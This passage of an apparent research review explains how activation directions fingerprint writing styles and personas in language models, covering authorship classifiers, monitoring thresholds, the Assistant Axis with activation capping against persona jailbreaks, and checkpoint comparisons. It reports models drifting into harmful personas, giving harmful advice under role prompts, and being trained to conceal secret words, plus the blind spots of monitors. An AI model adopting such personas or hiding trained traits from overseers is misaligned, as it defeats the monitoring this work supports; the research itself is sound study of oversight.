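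But *Silas Marner* is about a village weaver and *Mrs Dalloway* about a hostess in London more than a century after the weaver's youth, and the test excerpts came from the same two books as the training excerpts. The classifier could have relied on names, places and period vocabulary. Sarfati and colleagues therefore trained a non-linear classifier on 13 books by seven authors. It reached 75% accuracy, where chance is about 8%, and its mistakes were informative:

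| Author | Confusion between the author's own books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Books by the same author lie closer together in the activations than books by different authors, as expected if the activations reflect style. But Austen's novels, for example, also share a period and a social world, which may bring them closer. Melville's *Moby-Dick* and *Pierre* are an exception to this closeness. They were published a year apart, yet the classifier seldom confused them, so a fingerprint built from one might fail to identify the other.

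Two further results suggest that subject matter contributed. The linear classifier still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy when the tokens of every excerpt were in random order, so vocabulary alone was enough. A classifier that told Flaubert from Hugo with 79% accuracy in French reached 82% on English translations of the same novels. The translators chose the English words, so much of what carried over was probably subject matter, such as a provincial marriage in Flaubert and a revolutionary war in Hugo.

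In Sarfati and colleagues' best control for topic, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, and a linear classifier could still tell the two apart. Activations can evidently separate authors when the topics match, although a language model's style may be more uniform than a novelist's.

### Recognising a style or remembering a book

A model might also identify a famous novel because it has memorised the text. Sarfati and colleagues gave their models passages from the novels and found that the models could not continue them at any length. However, a model could associate a passage with its author without being able to recite it.

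In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) finetuned models to name the author of a single sentence, using three novels by each of 27 authors. They withheld one novel per author from finetuning to separate style from memory. On the withheld novels, the two best models, Llama-3-8b and Flan-T5-XL, were about 6.5 times as accurate as chance, so they had learned something that carries over from one book to another. All the models did better on new sentences from the novels used in finetuning, which means part of what they had learned was specific to those books.

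Hicke and Mimno also asked the two models to name the author of each sentence before finetuning. Llama was right for 33% of the sentences, while Flan-T5-XL got one right out of more than 8,000. Llama did best on famous authors. It named Dickens for 88% of his sentences but Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian few people now read, for 1.3% of hers. After finetuning, its accuracy rose to 62% for Corelli and fell to 44% for Dickens. Hicke and Mimno conclude that Llama relied partly on memorised text and that Flan-T5-XL learned the authors' styles during finetuning.

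They assume that a model without finetuning is unlikely to have a profile of each author's style, and so must name authors from memory. That assumption looks weaker for newer models, since Desai and colleagues found that one such model could name many peer reviewers from reviews that had never been public. Llama may well have been pretrained on all 81 books too, including any withheld from finetuning, so ruling out memory requires writing that the model cannot have seen.

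Hicke and Mimno then masked words in the sentences from the withheld novels. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by about 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5-XL, so the models did not rely mainly on names. Masking random words lowered accuracy at least as much as masking the same number of function words, which suggests that an author's choice of content words is part of the style. Deleting topical vocabulary to remove the subject would therefore also remove some of the style.

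In Hicke and Mimno's tests, shuffling the words made Flan-T5-XL do worse than a simple baseline that ignores word order. Their models were trained on ordinary sentences and had to choose among 27 candidates for text from unfamiliar books. Sarfati and colleagues obtained 97% on shuffled text, but they were separating two known books, apparently with a classifier trained on shuffled excerpts, and vocabulary is enough for that. Word order seems to matter more when a model can't rely on the vocabulary of a particular book.

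### Writers who are not famous

Most people who might want to trace their influence on a model are little-known writers, but their texts are still clearly distinguishable. Wang and colleagues studied 400 everyday writers: 150 Enron email senders, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. They trained classifiers on half of each person's texts and tested them on the other half. The true author was among the classifier's five best guesses for 80% of emails and for 90% to 96% of the other texts.

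Some of that success came from topic. Wang and colleagues had language models write each test text from a summary, without seeing any of the author's prose. For the journalists, the true author was among the top five guesses for 84% to 88% of these machine-written articles, probably because each journalist covered a distinct subject. For the bloggers, the figure was only 16% to 20%, compared with 96% for their real posts. The bloggers' own wording evidently mattered much more, though their posts also contained details that the summaries left out.

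Models were bad at reproducing that wording. Given five of a blogger's posts as examples, they wrote texts that a second classifier accepted as the blogger's only 17% to 21% of the time. Varying the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. These tests looked only at outputs, and a model may represent a style that it fails to produce from a prompt. The style vectors of Zhang and colleagues and Tran and colleagues came from ordinary users too, and adding them moved the output towards those users' writing.

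A little-known writer can have a fingerprint if there is enough of her text. With only a few texts, the topics don't average out, and a single post about a divorce could skew the direction. If the model has seen very little of a blogger's prose, the direction may represent chatty parenting blogs in general rather than her own style, and projections onto it would also be high for hundreds of other people.

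### Controls for a style fingerprint

Before ranking training documents against the columnist's fingerprint, researchers should test it on whole articles that were not used to build it. Holding out random paragraphs is not enough, because paragraphs from the same article share its names and subject. Articles she wrote after the model's training data ended, or never published, are preferable. If the fingerprint works only on her older, published columns, it may depend on the model having memorized them.

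Each of her columns should be compared with other writers' columns on the same topic, such as rents or schools. Haining Wang points to existing collections that allow this, including one of 13 *Guardian* columnists who wrote across four thematic sections, and to conversations in which different people discuss the same thing. A simple check is to train a classifier on topical words alone. If it identifies her articles almost as well as the fingerprint does, the topics don't match closely enough.

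The fingerprint should also draw on a writer's work on several subjects. When Wang and colleagues chose example emails on the same topic as the text the model had to write, the true author was among the top five guesses for only 36% of imitations, down from 69%. They suspect that examples from a single topic show too little of a writer's range.

Comparing her with her contemporaries helps separate her own style from period, register and house style. Suppose the difference between her columns and their neutral rewrites is (3, 0, 4), and the average difference for ten colleagues, with rewrites by the same model, is (3, 0, 1). Her colleagues share the 3 in the first position, so it isn't specific to her and could reflect human prose, newspaper prose or the current decade. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0, 3), which is a better candidate for her own style. Forensic text analysts similarly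 test whether two texts resemble each other more than they resemble a background population. Haining Wang notes that the topics in that population affect the result, so the colleagues need to cover her subjects too.

The hardest test is distinguishing an author from imitators. Sarfati and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate Woolf's prose from GPT-4.1's imitation of it, but they had trained the classifier on that contrast, so it may have learned to detect machine-written prose. For tracing, it is more useful to compare the columnist with people who write like her. If their articles project onto her fingerprint as strongly as her own do, the fingerprint represents a style that several writers share, and the training documents that match it best may be theirs.

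## Measuring a persona or style while the model is in use

Once a fingerprint has passed such controls, researchers can use it to monitor a model's responses. A reading takes four steps:

1. Choose the tokens to read, such as those of one whole response, and average their activations at the fingerprint's layer.
2. Project the average onto the fingerprint.
3. Compare the projection with a baseline, meaning the projections that ordinary use produces.
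4. Flag the response if its projection passes a threshold.

The unit direction for altruism in the earlier example is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a response has an averaged activation of (3, 2, 2), its projection onto that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Whether that is high depends on the baseline. If the projections of ordinary responses average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, this response is (3.4 − 2.0)/0.7 = 2 standard deviations above the average.

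If the baseline follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary responses exceed a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a service writes 100,000 responses a day, of which 100 show the persona. Even if the threshold catches all 100, it also flags about 2,300 ordinary responses, so only one flag in 24 is correct. A threshold of three standard deviations would cut the false alarms to about 135 but would miss weaker cases. Real projections may not follow a bell curve, so a percentile of the observed baseline is a safer threshold.

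The baseline should also come from the same kind of conversation as the responses. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) took readings along a direction for speaking as a user, in 100 long conversations where a model played the user. The readings fell as the conversations went on. They also depended on the prompt, averaging −1.69 when it gave only the user's goal, −1.65 when it added demographic details and −1.80 when it described how the user writes. A typical reading from late in a conversation could therefore look unusual beside a baseline of opening messages.

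### Choosing the tokens

A model computes activations for the prompt as well as for its own response. If a user pastes in one of the columnist's articles and asks for a summary, the prompt tokens may score high on her fingerprint even if the summary is in a plain style. Response tokens are better evidence that the model is using her style. A measurement at the last prompt token is a prediction of the response's style, because the model has processed the whole request but has not yet generated any text.

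Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built directions from all three positions (the prompt average, the last prompt token and the response average). They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters to score each character on five traits, such as extraversion. They then gave the model each character's self-description with a set of general questions, recorded its activations and fitted a direction for each trait to the scores. For a given trait, the directions from the three positions aligned reasonably well but were not identical, so a threshold calibrated at one position may not suit another.

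A monitor that reads only the response may also miss where the behaviour starts. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model towards autonomy, which made it less inclined to ask the user before acting. Steering only while the model processed the prompt lowered its tendency to ask by 0.64 standard deviations, while steering only during the response had no detectable effect. The model seems to largely settle whether to ask or act before it generates the first word of the response. This result may not hold for other designs, because this model carries information forward partly through a recurrent state, a running summary of earlier tokens.

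### Requested and unasked styles

A high reading does not show whether the user asked for the style. When Sun and Zhang instructed Qwen to be altruistic, its responses projected further onto the altruism vector. A request to imitate the columnist should likewise produce a high reading on her fingerprint. A high reading is more surprising when the user simply asks for an opinion piece about rents. The baseline for that request should therefore include only other requests that don't ask for an imitation. Even then, a high reading shows only that the style appeared without being requested, not where it came from.

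Personas that a model is asked to play may differ internally from some that emerge without being requested. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied linear classifiers to a model's activations to score whether the model represents a statement as true. It tested claims that historical figures would have believed but are now known to be false, such as the belief in Darwin's time that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompts, worked examples and finetuning on a persona could all make a model play such a figure with little change in these scores. Emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, changed the scores more than any of the role-playing did.

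A truth reading could therefore help distinguish a performance from a deeper change. It can't show that a user requested the persona, because finetuning can also produce a persona that leaves the scores nearly unchanged. It would also help little with the columnist, since writing in her style doesn't require any particular false belief.

### The Assistant Axis

A chat model usually speaks as a helpful assistant unless instructed otherwise. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) move away from that persona during use.

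Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, ranging from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), giving 1,200 responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial performances, which produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

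Next they computed the principal components of the role vectors, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

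To locate the default Assistant, Lu and colleagues had the models answer the same questions without a role. For each component, they placed the average activation on a scale where 0 and 1 were the two most extreme roles. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. The main way personas differ inside these models therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

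The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference rather than the first component, because that component might represent something else in another model.

Steering experiments support this interpretation. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen replied that it was Qwen. After being steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. When versions of the models without assistant training were steered along the same axis towards the Assistant, they described their purpose more often as that of a therapist or consultant and less often in religious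 terms. At least part of the Assistant persona therefore seems to come from pretraining.

However, the axis leaves out much of the information needed for a style fingerprint. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, and syntax is part of an author's style.

### Drift during a conversation

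Lu and colleagues then measured the models' positions along the axis during conversations. They had other language models play users seeking help with coding, writing or emotional problems, or discussing the nature of AI. For each subject they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

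The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was a turn earlier. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept readings high, while emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself and requests for a specific authorial voice lowered them. A drop may therefore reflect only a request to write in a particular style.

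Lu and colleagues tested whether drift in Qwen was related to harmful behaviour by giving the model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The first turn's reading correlated moderately with the rate of harmful responses in the second (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Far from that end, the rate depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The reading measures how far the model has moved from its default persona, and identifying which persona it has moved towards requires a separate direction.

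### Setting a floor with activation capping

A threshold can also trigger a correction. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, raises any activation that falls too low on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis at unit length and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If the axis is the example direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and $\tau$ is 2.0, an activation of (1, 2, 1) projects to 1.4. Capping adds the missing 0.6 along $v$, giving (1.36, 2, 1.48), which projects to 2.0. An activation of (3, 2, 2) already projects to 3.4, so capping leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both activations.

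To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 responses by the default Assistant and by the model in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections. The 25th best balanced preventing harm with preserving ability, and it was close to the default Assistant's average projection. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all late in the network.

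Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. These prompts try to get round a model's restrictions by assigning it a harmful persona, and without capping they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Capping did not hurt scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues seem to have selected the layers and threshold on the same tests, so the gain could be somewhat smaller on new ones. In one replayed conversation, uncapped Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening an artificial mind, while capped Qwen responded with caution. All the users in the drift experiments were simulated, and none of the models was a reasoning model or a frontier model.

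### One threshold across languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated their threshold in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages, mainly with Qwen3-32B. They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated.

Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise can't explain most of the difference between the axes. Similarity to the English axis was generally higher for languages with more pages on the web, averaging 0.846 for the most common group and 0.577 for the rarest.

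The default persona's position also varied by language. Yoo and colleagues projected the average default response in each language onto the English axis and compared it with the English threshold. Only English was above the threshold. The other 30 languages were below it, and those with fewer web pages generally fell further. The pattern held when they used only the first 96 tokens of each response, so it was not due to differences in length. A monitor using that threshold would report drift in 30 languages when the model was behaving as usual, and activation capping would alter its ordinary responses.

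A separate baseline for each language would correct for differences in the average score, but not for differences in the direction of the axis. The cosine similarity between the Swahili and English axes is 0.378, so a shift of 10 units along the Swahili axis is a shift of only 3.8 along the English one. Languages such as Swahili therefore need their own axis as well as their own threshold.

The mismatch had only a small effect on steering. In jailbreak tests across nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The English direction evidently keeps much of its effect in other languages, even where its threshold is wrong.

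Chinese was an exception to the pattern. Although it is one of the most common languages on the web, its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include some rule-following, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive subjects in Chinese. They couldn't test this because they didn't have the training data. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. No native speakers checked the translations.

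### Readings that do not control behaviour

A fingerprint can give accurate readings even if that direction hardly affects what the model writes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier on the activations separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

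The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding that direction made the model fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues built a second detection direction from the model's output weights by contrasting words that open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", with words that open confident ones. This direction cut fabrication to about 40%. It was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. On a harder set of questions, rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised the refusal rate for plausible-sounding inventions from 13% to 60%. The directions that best distinguished invented things from real ones were not the ones that best controlled the model's answers.

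A single direction in a model's activations can both detect a behaviour and control it. Galeone and colleagues found one for output format that detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code markers and, when added to the activations, stopped it from doing so. They also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction does not predict how well a behaviour can be steered, so researchers still have to test the steering itself.

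The second study, *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), examined risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realised one. Walsh and Barkett built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled. The settled prompt projected higher on this direction in 75% to 93% of new pairs, depending on the test set.

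Across all prompts, an increase of one standard deviation in the projection went with a wager about 84 Swiss francs larger, but this difference shrank to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts such as topic and amount. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection had a correlation of only 0.072 with the difference in wagers and 0.001 with the difference in stated risk preference. Steering in either direction did not change the median wager, though they steered only at one layer and at the final token, so a different intervention might have worked.

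Frising and Balcells's personality directions distinguished adjectives associated with each trait from their opposites. Steering with these directions changed which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but had limited influence on open-ended writing. For some behaviours, a direction may not even provide a reliable measurement. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that represents giving in when a user disputes an answer. Convincing candidates in both models failed its validation checks, while a control direction passed them.

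A direction can be useful for monitoring without controlling behaviour, as long as its readings track what the model writes. Researchers could test the columnist's fingerprint with a matched comparison based on Walsh and Barkett's, sampling many responses to the same prompt and asking readers which ones sound most like her. If those responses don't have higher projections, the fingerprint is probably detecting something in the prompts, such as their subject.

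### Comparing readings with behaviour

Personascope, which Berczi, Kim and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only a model's text, not its weights. It gives the model 30 test items, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The results are combined into two scores, each from 0 to 1. Persona-Adoption Depth measures how fully the model identifies as the persona and whether it stays in character under pressure, such as when told to step out of the role. Value Drift measures how far the model's behaviour shifts towards harm, mostly through tests of refusals and values.

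Berczi and colleagues turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways:

| Method | Persona-Adoption Depth | Value Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Finetuning, with a tag that triggers the persona | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Finetuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions said they were Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the one with a system prompt offered advice. The system prompt's wording also mattered. "You are Lord Voldemort", with no instruction to stay in character, still gave a depth of 0.85 but a drift of only 0.18, so a persona can strongly affect how a model speaks without much affecting how it acts.

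Readings on the Assistant Axis probably correspond more closely to depth than to drift, because the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant. Both groups studied Llama 3.3 70B, so researchers could check this by taking both measurements on the same responses.

Behavioural scores can depend on how a question is worded. When Berczi and colleagues asked a leading question, the finetuned model with a tag described itself as a subordinate aide 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked an open question. Most configurations had only eight samples per test. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge changed the depth scores by no more than 0.01, although this check covered only the four Voldemorts.

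Judges can also give a model more credit for what it says than for what it does, as in Sun and Zhang's forgiveness tests. Something similar happened in a game about making amends, where their altruism vector tripled the judge's ratings but raised the sum Qwen offered by only 50%.

Activation readings suit continuous monitoring better than Personascope does, because they can be taken from ordinary responses as the model writes them. Personascope requires interrupting the conversation with its own questions, which might change the persona. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a few requests for practical explanations brought Qwen back from the role of an insider-trading broker to the Assistant.

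Personascope would also be a poor test for the columnist's style. A model can write like her without claiming to be her, which would give it a low depth score. Her style also wouldn't necessarily make the model more harmful. Even when the models fully adopted the persona of Marie Curie, their Value Drift stayed near zero. A behavioural check for writing style has to score the prose itself, using readers or a style measure that ignores topic.

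## Comparing a model's activations before and after training

Researchers can't tell from a high reading on the columnist's fingerprint when the model learned her style. If they have a checkpoint from before a training stage, they can run the same text through the model from before and after that stage, then subtract the earlier activations from the later ones. The difference is how that stage changed the model's activations on that text.

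### The same token in two checkpoints

At layer $\ell$ and token position $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{after}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{\ell,j}$$

Both versions of the model must process the same tokens, or $\delta$ would also include the difference between the texts. Suppose the activation at one token is (1, 2, 1) before training and (3, 2, 2) after it. The difference is (2, 0, 1), and its projection onto the altruism direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is 2.0. This equals the rise in the altruism reading, from 1.4 to 3.4. Researchers can also examine $\delta$ without a fingerprint, which helps when nobody knows what training changed.

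The subtraction is meaningful only if each number stands for the same thing in both versions. If training swapped the positions of the first two numbers without changing the model's behaviour, an activation of (3, 2, 2) would become (2, 3, 2), and the altruism reading would fall by 0.6 although the model was no less altruistic. Models trained separately from different random starting weights can differ in this way. A finetuned model starts from the earlier model's weights and usually stays close to them, so the numbers in its activations mostly keep their meaning.

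*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested how much training a model can undergo before this breaks down. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on one model's activations. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If finetuning rearranges the coordinates, the reconstructions should get worse.

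The pair trained on Qwen2.5-7B worked about as well or better on lightly finetuned versions of that model. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model but was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. With Llama-3.3-70B, even light finetuning made the reconstructions worse. Poor reconstruction could mean that the coordinates changed, or that the activations hold unfamiliar content in unchanged coordinates. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that comparisons are safer across short stages of training. Xiao and Aranguri avoid the issue by running both versions' responses through the earlier model, but this captures only changes that show up in the text.

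### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method for working out what a model was finetuned on without seeing the finetuning data. They call it the Activation Difference Lens. It has three steps:

1. Both versions read 10,000 texts from a general pretraining collection, which have nothing to do with the finetuning.
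2. At the middle layer, the researchers subtract the activations for each of the first five tokens and average over the texts, which gives one vector per position.
3. They translate these vectors into words and steer with them.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one text. If $\delta$ is (1, 2, 0) on one text and (1, −2, 0) on another, the average is (1, 0, 0), the part the two texts share. The lens therefore finds changes that are present whatever text the model is given.

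The main tool for the translation is Patchscope. The finetuned model receives a prompt that lists several words, each written twice with an arrow between, and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to continue with words that the vector resembles. The example words can leak into the answer, so Minder and colleagues used three sets of them and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. They also tried 30 scaling strengths and had GPT-5-mini choose the one that produced the most coherent group of tokens. This choice favours results that look meaningful, so the method needs a baseline.

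To steer the finetuned model, they added the vector at every token while the model answered 20 everyday requests. They used the greatest strength that kept the answers coherent.

### Results on 33 finetuned models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models, finetuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as one about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice and become more widely misaligned, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word. The last had trained on sequences of numbers.

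At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model. The baseline was each version's average activation, without the subtraction. Steering also made answers to unrelated prompts more like the finetuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

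Tokens like these need interpreting, so GPT-5 acted as an investigator. It received the tokens, the steered answers and ordinary answers, and in some conditions it could question both versions of the model. A second model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5 against the true finetuning objective. The baseline investigator had only the ordinary answers and its own questions.

| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
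|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens evidently supplied information that fifty questions did not. But a grade of 2 requires little. For a false-fact model, it means naming the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require particular facts, such as the false oven temperature. The investigator with the lens usually found the subject of the training data but much less often its details. The lens's advantage held when a different model did the investigating or the grading.

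### A trait with no sign of it in the data

The model finetuned only on number sequences is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that came to prefer cats. Researchers call this subliminal learning because the model acquires a preference from data that seem unrelated to it.

The comparison revealed the model's love of cats. The ten most likely Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although 95% of the probability was on an arrow copied from the prompt's pattern. Steering turned the joke about the barista into an offer of "cozy cat coffee". GPT-5 identified the love of cats without asking the model any questions.

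However, the lens revealed only the trait, not its source, since nothing in the results suggested that the model was trained on numbers. Minder and colleagues left this model out of their test of whether steered text resembles the finetuning data, because text about cats looks nothing like a list of numbers. In the false-fact models, the trait and the data had the same subject, so identifying the trait came close to describing the data.

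A model could pick up the columnist's style in a similar way. If developers finetuned it on responses from another model that wrote like her, it might learn her style even though the data contained none of her articles. Comparing checkpoints could then show that the style grew stronger during finetuning, but searching the finetuning data for her sentences would find nothing. This is only a possibility, because the cat-loving model is a single case and was the only openly available model that reliably showed its trained preference. A liking for cats is also much simpler than a prose style.

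### Why the trace appears and how to remove it

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every finetuning document is about baking, a model can predict them slightly better by leaning towards baking all the time. They tested this by removing the lean. With $v$ as the averaged difference at unit length, they replaced each activation of the finetuned model with

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{after}} - \big((h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

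This restores the earlier model's value along $v$ and leaves the components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. If $v$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation (3, 2, 2) from the first example becomes (1.8, 2, 0.4), whose projection onto $v$ is 1.4, the same as before training.

In all three models they tested, this made the finetuned version worse at predicting the finetuning documents. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of general web text, as we would expect if a constant bias towards baking hurts predictions on other text. As a control, they removed directions taken from the difference between two random tokens of chat text, which had very little effect.

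Gemma 3 1B was an exception. Removing the lean made it slightly worse on web text, but so did removing the control directions. Minder and colleagues think finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the old values along any direction disrupted the model. So even in a small model, finetuning on a narrow dataset can shift activations enough to make the results of this kind of test unclear.

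If the trace arises because the finetuning documents share a subject, adding varied data should weaken it. One experiment added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to a fixed set of 40,000 false-fact documents in the finetuning data. Even 4,000 web texts substantially reduced the trace. With equal numbers of web texts and false-fact documents, no investigator averaged above grade 2. With twice as much web text as false-fact text, steering had almost no more effect than the baseline. In Qwen, some relevant tokens remained at every ratio tested.

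Adding web text also made the models believe the false facts less. In Llama, the first 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the baseline and also reduced belief. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can keep much of what it learned while the trace fades. The training may still have had an effect even if the lens shows no trace.

### Describing a difference in words

Patchscope returns single tokens, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes whole phrases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the autoencoder's verbaliser, the half that writes the descriptions, to the difference between the activations of two versions of a model. Because the verbaliser was trained only on ordinary activations, they first checked that its descriptions reflect the addition and subtraction of activations. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man"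 and looked for "queen" in the description. Across 30,176 such analogies, the descriptions contained the right answer 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then studied finetuned versions of four models, each trained to conceal a secret word, with 20 words per model. The original and finetuned models were given the same neutral prompts, which contained no hint of the word. Descriptions of the difference in their activations included the secret word for most of the finetuned versions, most reliably at tokens before the user's message, where the message's content could not have affected the result. The finetuned model did not have to write anything.

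Most descriptions named a version's own hidden word far more often than other versions' words. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbaliser mentioned for every version. Testing only those two words would have made the verbaliser seem very successful, so a description needs to be compared with descriptions of models that lack the trait.

Extra training on activation differences improved the verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B. For seven secret words it had not been trained on, it named the right word in 35.8% of its descriptions, up from 9.2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

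On models finetuned to give harmful advice, the simpler lens still did better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the investigator test on three such versions of Qwen2.5-7B and obtained these average grades:

| Method | Average grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
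| Questions to the two versions only | 1.80 |

The verbaliser lost marks partly because nearly all its descriptions opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone". The investigator took these labels for the main finding and overlooked the bad advice. Such labels would be a particular problem when tracing a writing style, because if the verbaliser described a difference as "opinion-column tone", researchers would have to check that it doesn't describe most differences that way.

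### Beliefs learned from everyday reactions

Comparing checkpoints can also show whether a persona's direction depends on the training data or on chance. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, finetuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each dataset had about 343 reactions, all written as if by someone who held one particular belief about themselves, which was that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions rarely named the belief.

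Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire in which every question offered six replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the respondent explains an event, the trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7% by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. On separate factual questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones.

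Wu and colleagues found a direction for each belief by subtracting the untrained model's activations from the trained model's and averaging the differences over 12 questions. They did this for two training runs with different random seeds. In the three models they compared, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, so the random seed had very little effect on the direction.

But this agreement doesn't show that the direction represents the belief. All six datasets also taught the models to give brief, personal replies, so all six directions probably share a large component. If training on "worthless" changed the activations by (10, 1) and training on "worthy" changed them by (10, −1), the cosine similarity would be 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the parts that concern the belief are opposites. Agreement between seeds would be more informative if compared with agreement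 between different beliefs.

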